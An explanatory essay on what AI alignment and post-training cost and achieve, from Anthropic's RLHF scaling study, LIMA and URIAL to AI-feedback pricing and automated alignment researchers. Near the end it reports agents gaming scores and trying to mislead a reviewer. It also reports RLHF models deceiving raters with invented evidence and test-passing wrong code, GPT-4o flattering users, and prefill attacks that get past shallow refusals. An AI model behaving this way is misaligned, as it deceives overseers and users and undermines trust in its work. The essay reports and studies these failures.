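In the main experiment on model size, Anthropic applied RLHF to seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse one in training. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

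The researchers compared the tuned and untuned models on seven standard tests, including HellaSwag. The small models got worse on many of them. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed level when it did. Small models also got worse at programming, while large ones got better, although the feedback contained almost no code.

The effect of worked examples fits OpenAI's remark. If tuning only makes an existing ability easier to bring out, its advantage should disappear once users can bring out the same ability with a prompt. In the programming test, a prompt with a couple of code examples even did slightly better than RLHF on the 52-billion-parameter model.

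Bai and colleagues also measured how the reward changed as training moved each model away from its starting point. For much of the training, it followed a nearly straight line:

$$\text{reward} \approx a_N + b\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $a_N$ is the starting reward of a model with N parameters, and b is the slope. The lines for different sizes were roughly parallel, so a larger model started with a higher reward and gained about as much from the same amount of change. The researchers explain the square root by supposing that the changes were small. A small change in the model's probabilities alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. The researchers also conjecture that RLHF selects among behaviors the model already has on the straight part of the line, and that new skills might appear as a departure from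 that line.

These results don't show that size alone is enough to prevent a loss of ability. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons were of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the feedback more useful to models of that size. Ordinary PPO also lowered InstructGPT's HellaSwag score even at 175 billion parameters, while Anthropic's large models improved on that test. The two teams used different feedback and different training before the reinforcement learning step, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

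Crowdworkers preferred the tuned versions even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. But tuning made these small models less accurate on other tasks, the kind of loss Leike calls a performance tax.

More recent models don't show the same dependence on size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions, mostly on mathematics, and found substantial gains for small models and mixed, often marginal ones for large models. Developers now tune models on much more than preferences about conversation, and the study didn't separate the effects of the different kinds of tuning. Still, its results are a reason not to treat Anthropic's threshold of roughly 10 billion parameters as a general law.

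### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further than OpenAI's remark. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model. They trained LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

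Training took very little computation. The team made at most 15 passes over about 750,000 tokens of examples. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 0.05 petaflop/s-days, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to tune its largest InstructGPT model.

In the main test, crowdworkers compared LIMA's answer with another model's on each of 300 prompts, and could call a tie.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer was better or tied |
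|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

When GPT-4 was the judge, the results followed the same trends, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that half were excellent and six failed to meet the request.

LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, so LIMA's win doesn't show which tuning method was better, although people often cite it as evidence that RLHF is unnecessary. A fairer comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which the LIMA team made by training the same LLaMA model on 52,000 other examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement,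 while filtering them for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA also used more human judgment than its size suggests. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where volunteers had written the answers and, in many cases, voted on them. The team took only the top answer to a Stack Exchange question, and only if it scored at least 10. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves, and they list the mental effort of making such examples as the method's main limitation.

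A small amount of the right kind of data can make a model much better at longer conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges in six of ten test chats. After the team added 30 sample dialogues, failures dropped from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training examples involved harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six out of ten of the malicious ones. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

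*LIMA* doesn't show that its examples taught only a format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better on grade-school mathematics and on questions that take several steps to answer. This result is compatible with the claim that tuning can work with very little data, but it counts against the idea that any well-written set of answers will bring out whatever a model can do.

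### Three examples and no training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A 1,011-token prompt with a short description of a good assistant and three sample answers goes before every request. This is a more careful version of the few-shot prompt that OpenAI had tried on GPT-3.

To see what tuning changes, the researchers first had a tuned version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 answer 1,000 questions. At each position, they gave the untuned model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model chose next. The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

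These percentages understate the importance of tuning, because the untuned model was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. The first few words largely determine whether a text becomes an answer, a refusal or another question. The untuned model did badly when given only a simple template and no sample answers.

To compare whole answers, the team used 800 ordinary requests and 200 designed to elicit harmful content. GPT-4 scored the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the others for safety. These are the averages over all six qualities:

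| Pretrained model | No sample answers | Three sample answers | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Giving the two stronger pretrained models three sample answers worked better than the official tuning. The margins were small and the judges were chatbots, although people agreed with them on 87.8% of pairwise comparisons. Even the smallest model's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight. The researchers don't recommend giving up tuning altogether, and say it may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents.

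*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models. It used MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10.

| Pretrained model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
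| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two rows are the cases in which Lin and colleagues had reported that prompting did better, and URIAL still gave the better first answer in both. It did worse on every other model, and for GPT-4 it trailed by one point on the first answer and four points on the second. The second answers were poor partly because every example in the prompt ends after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples, the second-answer score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

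More examples didn't close the gap either, because the gains leveled off after 10 to 30. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning with the same examples did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on second ones. So prompting can replace a small amount of fine-tuning on demonstrations when the user asks only one question, but it did not replace the full tuning that went into GPT-4 or Llama-3.

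Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable next token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, an untuned Mistral model (v0.2) scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did well under almost any settings, and this reliability is part of what a developer gains from tuning.

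### Shallow safety training

Cheap tuning may also be easy to undo. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response, and linked this to several kinds of attack. If a model's refusal depends on how its answer begins, someone who supplies the opening words may get it to continue with harmful content.

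Lin and colleagues had observed the same concentration in early tokens, but here it is a weakness. It suggests that safety training took few resources partly because its effect was limited. Training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and the resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of a response.

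### The hypothesis in 2026

Much of the argument over superficial alignment has been about what "knowledge" and "format" mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures how long a program one needs, given a particular model, to reach a certain level of performance on a task. By this measure, adapting a pretrained model can take as little as a few kilobytes of information. Reaching strong performance with that model often takes far more, up to gigabytes, but after post-training a very short program achieves the same result. Post-training therefore makes it much easier to reach performance that pretraining already made possible.

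Results from tests of models' internal workings are similarly mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models represent a text and use that representation to answer a question about it. From the middle layers onward, the researchers could swap the text's representations between a base model and its post-trained version without changing the answer, as the hypothesis predicts. But post-training had also changed early layers and how the question drew on the text, and in some models less of the relevant information reached the point where the answer began. Those changes affected the quality of the answers as well as their format.

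Small datasets can have broad effects on a strong model. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long office tasks also improved its results on a software engineering test. The training seems to have brought out a general ability the model already had, such as checking its work, but the experiment can't rule out that the model learned something new.

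The type of training also doesn't settle whether a capability is new or was already in the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a strong KL penalty may only amplify behavior the model could already produce.

The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that most of what a tuned assistant can do comes from pretraining and that a small amount of well-chosen data can bring out much of it. The stronger claim, that tuning changes only the format, doesn't hold up. InstructGPT fits the modest version, since giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead but didn't remove it.

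### Pretrained models that have read chatbots

Using these experiments to explain what happened in 2022 is a problem because newer pretrained models may have been trained on many of the chatbot answers that have filled the internet since ChatGPT's release that November. Such a model would have been exposed to the assistant's style before anyone tuned it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' output "cannot be excluded" for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, the models Lin and colleagues used.

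URIAL also borrowed more directly from tuned models. Lin and colleagues noticed that people liked how ChatGPT and GPT-4 structure their answers, and wrote their sample answers in that style. Three plainer examples raised the smallest Llama-2 model's score only from 2.90 to 3.18, while the restyled ones raised it to 4.33. RLHF had already shown which style people prefer, and URIAL's cost doesn't include what was spent to learn that.

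The problem is less serious for the older experiments. Anthropic trained its seven models before ChatGPT existed, and Meta released the LLaMA model behind LIMA only three months after ChatGPT came out. GPT-3's training data contained no chatbot answers of this kind, and GPT-3 remains the best evidence of what a 2020 model offered. Judging GPT-3 by how easy it is to tune a 2024 model would therefore overestimate how ready it was. This also matters for judging how long researchers using the method had to wait for better pretrained models.

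A cleaner test is now possible because researchers have begun to pretrain models only on old text, as in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). If a thousand examples written by people turned such a model into a good assistant, chatbot text in its pretraining data could not be the reason. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model limited to historical text is also trained on much less text.

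### When feedback training pays for itself

Anthropic's researchers called the gains of their large models "alignment bonuses". A forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, generalizes this idea. A technique would have a negative alignment tax if it made a system more capable by making it more aligned. The post's main example is RLHF, since GPT-4 is better aligned and far more useful than its untuned version. The post adds that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF, probably more because they needed it to compete than out of concern about catastrophic risk.

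The claim depends on comparing the tuned model with the raw pretrained one. Hardly any company would now sell a raw model to the public, so the realistic unaligned alternative is a model tuned only to be helpful. One reader replied that if a developer told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, the model's capabilities would probably improve. Compared with that model, training to avoid harm has a positive alignment tax, and refusals are the part users notice.

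Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Anthropic's data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which replies people would find less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Some early assistants that were trained too heavily on harmlessness recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The conflict was milder in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

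Another reader pointed out that a technique can improve a model and still be a tax if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved the model more. By that standard, InstructGPT's tax was probably still negative for OpenAI in 2022, when money spent on tuning improved models more than money spent on further pretraining.

A third reply to the post said that alignment work can make models more useful on average even if a safe, very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors agreed, and said this was why they hoped researchers would find techniques that also make the safe system easier to build.

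## What feedback and post-training cost in later models

InstructGPT's labels probably cost OpenAI between $300,000 and $500,000. Meta bought far more feedback for Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, released eighteen months after InstructGPT. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons between pairs of answers and 27,540 demonstrations.

In *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Meta paid about $8 million for the comparisons. He assumed vendors' market rates and had no figures from Meta. In an earlier post, *Llama 2*, he had put the cost at $20 million before noticing that he had confused prompts with turns of a conversation, and that post's summary still gives $25 million. The estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

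Meta spent $8 million on labels, 16 to 27 times as much as OpenAI had, mainly because it bought more of them at a similar price. Meta's comparisons come to about $5.60 each, and OpenAI's roughly 65,000 demonstrations and rankings come to between $4.60 and $7.60 each. Meta may have got less for each dollar, since each of OpenAI's rankings covered several answers.

Pretraining computation grew much less than feedback did. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.7 times the computation used for GPT-3. Feedback therefore became more expensive relative to pretraining computation, whereas a fixed development cost would have become relatively cheaper.

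Meta needed so many comparisons partly because its models kept changing. As in 2017, old comparisons were a poor guide to a newer model's behavior, so Meta collected new ones every week. Its reward models were still improving with more data when the collection ended. After checking 180 examples, however, the team found that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the labelers' demonstrations, and suggested shifting effort from writing answers to comparing them.

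### Six cents for a judgment

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons. Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles.

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the saving for comparisons of two Reddit summaries. They took GPT-4's prices at the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. Each judgment required 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. They counted every judgment twice, because a model tends to favor an answer for its position and the order has to be reversed:

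$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The estimate for human labeling uses the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67. Labeling with the model was therefore about eleven times cheaper. The comparison leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the automatic labeling, as well as the cost of pretraining and tuning the model so that it could label usefully.

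The cheap AI labels worked about as well as human labels on this task. Human raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the one trained on human feedback, and they split evenly between the two in a direct comparison. (Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the AI judge in these experiments, not GPT-4.) In a test of harmless dialogue, raters found 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's.

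But AI labels differ from human ones. For helpfulness in dialogue, a reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for one trained on human labels. Meta also tested GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed with Meta's labelers on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own reward model and the 50% expected from guessing.

*HRLAIF* (2024) found an even larger difference in price. Using GPT-3.5 to label nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32, while having three people judge a single pair cost ¥6.3. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A procedure with several stages raised its overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the price to only ¥0.35.

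These figures show that one kind of alignment work has become cheaper, at least where a model can judge about as well as a layperson. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Some developers send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Human judgments will then cost more on average, because people no longer handle the easy cases.

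### Spending on human data since 2023

The total cost of human feedback did not fall even though individual judgments became cheaper. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute for leading models in 2024. They added up revenue estimates for labeling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the sum with the combined reported training costs of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

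The labeling total covers vendors' revenue from every customer and project, including work on unreleased models, while the computation total covers only the final runs of six released models. This mismatch overstates labeling relative to computation. The labeling total also omits people whom the laboratories employ directly, which has the opposite effect.

Counting only final runs leaves out most spending on research computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computation in 2024. Based on stock market filings, the shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. If human data cost 3.1 times as much as final runs at each company, it would equal roughly 30% of research computation spending at OpenAI, 70% at MiniMax and 38% at Z.ai.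 On this rough calculation, human data is a very large expense but smaller than computation as a whole.

Zhu and Kang's growth figure is less believable. They report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while training computation grew 1.3-fold. They cite Bloomberg's figure of about $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue. If the whole market was $1 billion that year, 88-fold growth would put it at about $11 million in 2023, hardly more than Lambert thinks Meta spent on Llama 2 alone. The 88-fold figure may be an average of company growth rates. Zhu and Kang attribute much of it to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to continue. Bloomberg also reported that Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, but this was the company's own forecast.

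Zhu and Kang's two case studies rest on assumed prices. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computation to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that an expert would charge $100 per example, which would bring the cost of the data to $14 million, but nobody has shown that MiniMax paid people to write the examples. A developer facing such a bill has good reason to have a model generate the data instead.

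In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate the cost of hiring people to write a model's pretraining text from scratch, rather than the cost of post-training. They assume that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even with these low-cost assumptions, the text for each of the 64 models they studied would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and usually no more than a thousand times as much.

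Developers have mostly not paid the writers of their training text, so that cost doesn't belong in a tally of actual spending, but it helps explain why tuning looked cheap. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, and assuming three words for every four tokens, the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 would have cost about $480 million to write. InstructGPT's labelers and researchers cost perhaps $1.5 million. They could achieve so much on that budget partly because millions of other people had already written the training text without being paid for this use of it.

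### Post-training's share of computation

Several developers have published computing budgets that can be compared with InstructGPT's 1.8%. The first two models after InstructGPT in this table started from scratch, and the last two started from an already pretrained model.

| Model | Post-training computation | Total or base used for the share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 65 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 (pretraining only) | 1.8% |
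| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,788,000 | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | 4,000 GPU-hours | 250,000 | 1.6% |
| Indic-language model | 18,000 GPU-hours | 53,200 | 34% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, reinforcement learning only | 1,697 GPU-hours | 2,024 | 84% |

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, which cost $10,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is a tenth of InstructGPT's share of training compute. But DeepSeek taught the model to reason by training it on the output of its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours do not include the training of R1. A company with a strong model can post-train the next one very cheaply, just as OpenAI could reuse its labels and code.

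Post-training's share also depends on the unit of measurement. In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training takes 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only about 0.6% of the arithmetic operations, because the processors ran less efficiently at this stage. InstructGPT's figure is based on operations, so 0.6% is the closer comparison.

The high post-training shares come from small projects that adapted someone else's model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 GPU-hours of further pretraining, 17,205 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning, which puts post-training at 34% of the total. That share would be smaller if the total included the original model's pretraining. The total also leaves out discarded runs and experiments, which can be large. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), counting failed attempts raised the reinforcement learning total from 1,697 GPU-hours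 to 2,472.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days, and puts the total cost of training at $2.75 million. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because theory gives little guidance on which will work. Reasoning models' long answers also made testing expensive.

Some alignment work now happens outside post-training, so a measure of post-training's share would miss it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds short reflections to the pretraining text, where they make up about 0.55% of the mixture. One version also has a separate stage of annotated documents, which took about 30% as long as the 3-billion-parameter model's full pretraining run. The paper attributes this overhead to wasteful padding in the software.

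### Joint costs

Nearly all of InstructGPT's tuning can reasonably be counted as alignment, since its purpose was to make GPT-3 follow requests. Post-training can't be counted this way when most of it teaches a model to write software, solve mathematics problems and use tools. For CantoneseLLM v2, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took five times as many GPU-hours as all the other stages combined. Treating those GPU-hours as an alignment cost would mean including the training in mathematics.

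Accountants face the same difficulty when one process makes two products, such as wool and mutton from the same sheep. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the farmer's expenses between them. In an invented budget, a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $45 million on post-training.

| Post-training expense | Cost | Cut if alignment were not wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and tools | $25 million | No |
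| Demonstrations and comparisons for ordinary requests | $9 million | No |
| Shared software and staff | $6 million | No |
| Training to refuse harmful requests and admit uncertainty | $3 million | Yes |
| Safety testing | $2 million | Yes |

Alignment costs $45 million, or 45% of pretraining, if it includes all post-training, and $5 million, or 5%, if it includes only the expenses that the company would cut. If the company triples its spending on coding, mathematics and tools to $75 million the next year and changes nothing else, the second figure stays at 5%, but the first rises to 95% even though the company does no more alignment work.

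The narrower rule is better for estimating what a competitor could save by skimping on alignment, but it has problems. It counts the $9 million for training on ordinary requests as a product expense, although most of InstructGPT's tuning was this kind of training. If the baseline were the raw pretrained model, the $9 million would also count as an alignment cost, bringing the total to $14 million. The rule also assigns none of the shared $6 million to alignment, and it leaves out sales lost to needless refusals and delays caused by safety failures.

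Comparing InstructGPT's 1.8% with a modern model's post-training share is therefore a mistake, whether the modern share is large or small. A rising share may only mean that developers are spending more to improve coding ability, and a tiny one like DeepSeek-V3's may leave out spending that was counted in another model's budget.

### Automated alignment researchers

Human labor accounted for about 95% of InstructGPT's estimated cost, so cheaper labor could lower the price of alignment more than cheaper computation could. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports an experiment on replacing some of that labor with AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that automated safety fine-tuning for problems such as sycophancy and political bias. The August study was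 broader and compared its agents with people.

The agents worked on one of ten failures at a time:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by an attack |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
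| Deception | Under pressure, asserts what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing |

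For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small model, usually with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests and rejected it if its general ability had clearly fallen. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

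Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference looks especially large in Anthropic's chart for deception, where the agents' method closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

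An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, and testing 150 methods takes about 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed $3 an hour. The whole search for one failure would cost about $1,185, roughly what one researcher earns in an eight-hour day. This estimate applies only to additional searches, because it excludes the labor of building the system and choosing and validating the tests.

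Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own large models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing the training data, and about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the new procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 optimized the same kind of audit score that Anthropic then used to measure success. The production training also had to cover much more than ten failures.

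The paper version of the study has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents need a test to improve against, and a new or very rare failure may not have one. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which now makes up much of developers' post-training. They tested for losses of ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following.

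They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from these 39 attempts, but checking for cheating is another expense, and it would grow if agents became better at hiding what they do.

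The savings may not extend to alignment problems that lack a clear test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such problems could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then spend very little on alignment and wrongly believe that its system was aligned.

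## Models that pleased raters and still failed

People can also approve of work that contains serious errors. If a developer trains a model on that approval, the model may become more popular without getting better, and fixing the problem later takes money or time. The over-optimized summaries of 2020 read so badly that they were easy to catch, but the failures described here were harder to catch because the models' answers, or their reports on their own work, looked fine.

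### Reading questions and programs, 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after RLHF. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

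The team designed the rewards to match ordinary people's judgments. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The specialized one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

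The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
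| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. Each reading question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. After the models were trained with the specialized reward, readers were wrong more often than that.

The first two columns of figures also show what kind of mistake people made, because approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while rejecting a right answer raises the error rate but lowers the approval rate. If the share of correct answers had stayed the same, almost all the additional programming errors would have come from approving wrong programs. Under the same assumption, about 11 points of the 16-point rise in the error rate with the specialized reading reward would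 have come from approving wrong answers, and 5 from rejecting right ones.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model's argument sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed readers that something was wrong. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. People found this code hard to read and relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. This happened despite people spending slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

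The time limits explain much of this result. At 250 words a minute, reading the passage once would take about 15 minutes, so nobody could have read it properly in the three minutes allowed. Wen and colleagues did not test whether people with more time would also be misled, but they point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend a minute on a comparison. The programming experiment was also not strictly RLHF, because its reward came from a pair of tests rather than a model of human preferences.

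The team found the problem only because it had an answer key. When it trained models directly on correctness, they got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. The better reward worked, but it would be expensive for a developer who had to buy one. The answer key for the reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit. Raters in the study earned $3 for a correct three-minute judgment. At that rate of $1 a minute, 15 minutes of reading by three to five people would cost $45 to $75, or 15 to 25 times as much as the three-minute judgment. The ratio would be lower if each reader answered several questions about a passage.

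A cheaper option is to have two people check each answer and accept it only if both approve. If their mistakes were independent, the share of wrong programs accepted would fall from 48% to 23%, lower than before RLHF. On the reading task, 42–49% of wrong answers would still be accepted, slightly more than before RLHF. But an argument that persuades one hurried reader will often persuade another, so the true figures would be higher.

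Automatic detection did not work either. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### A thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

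OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback costs a company almost nothing because users give it for free. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

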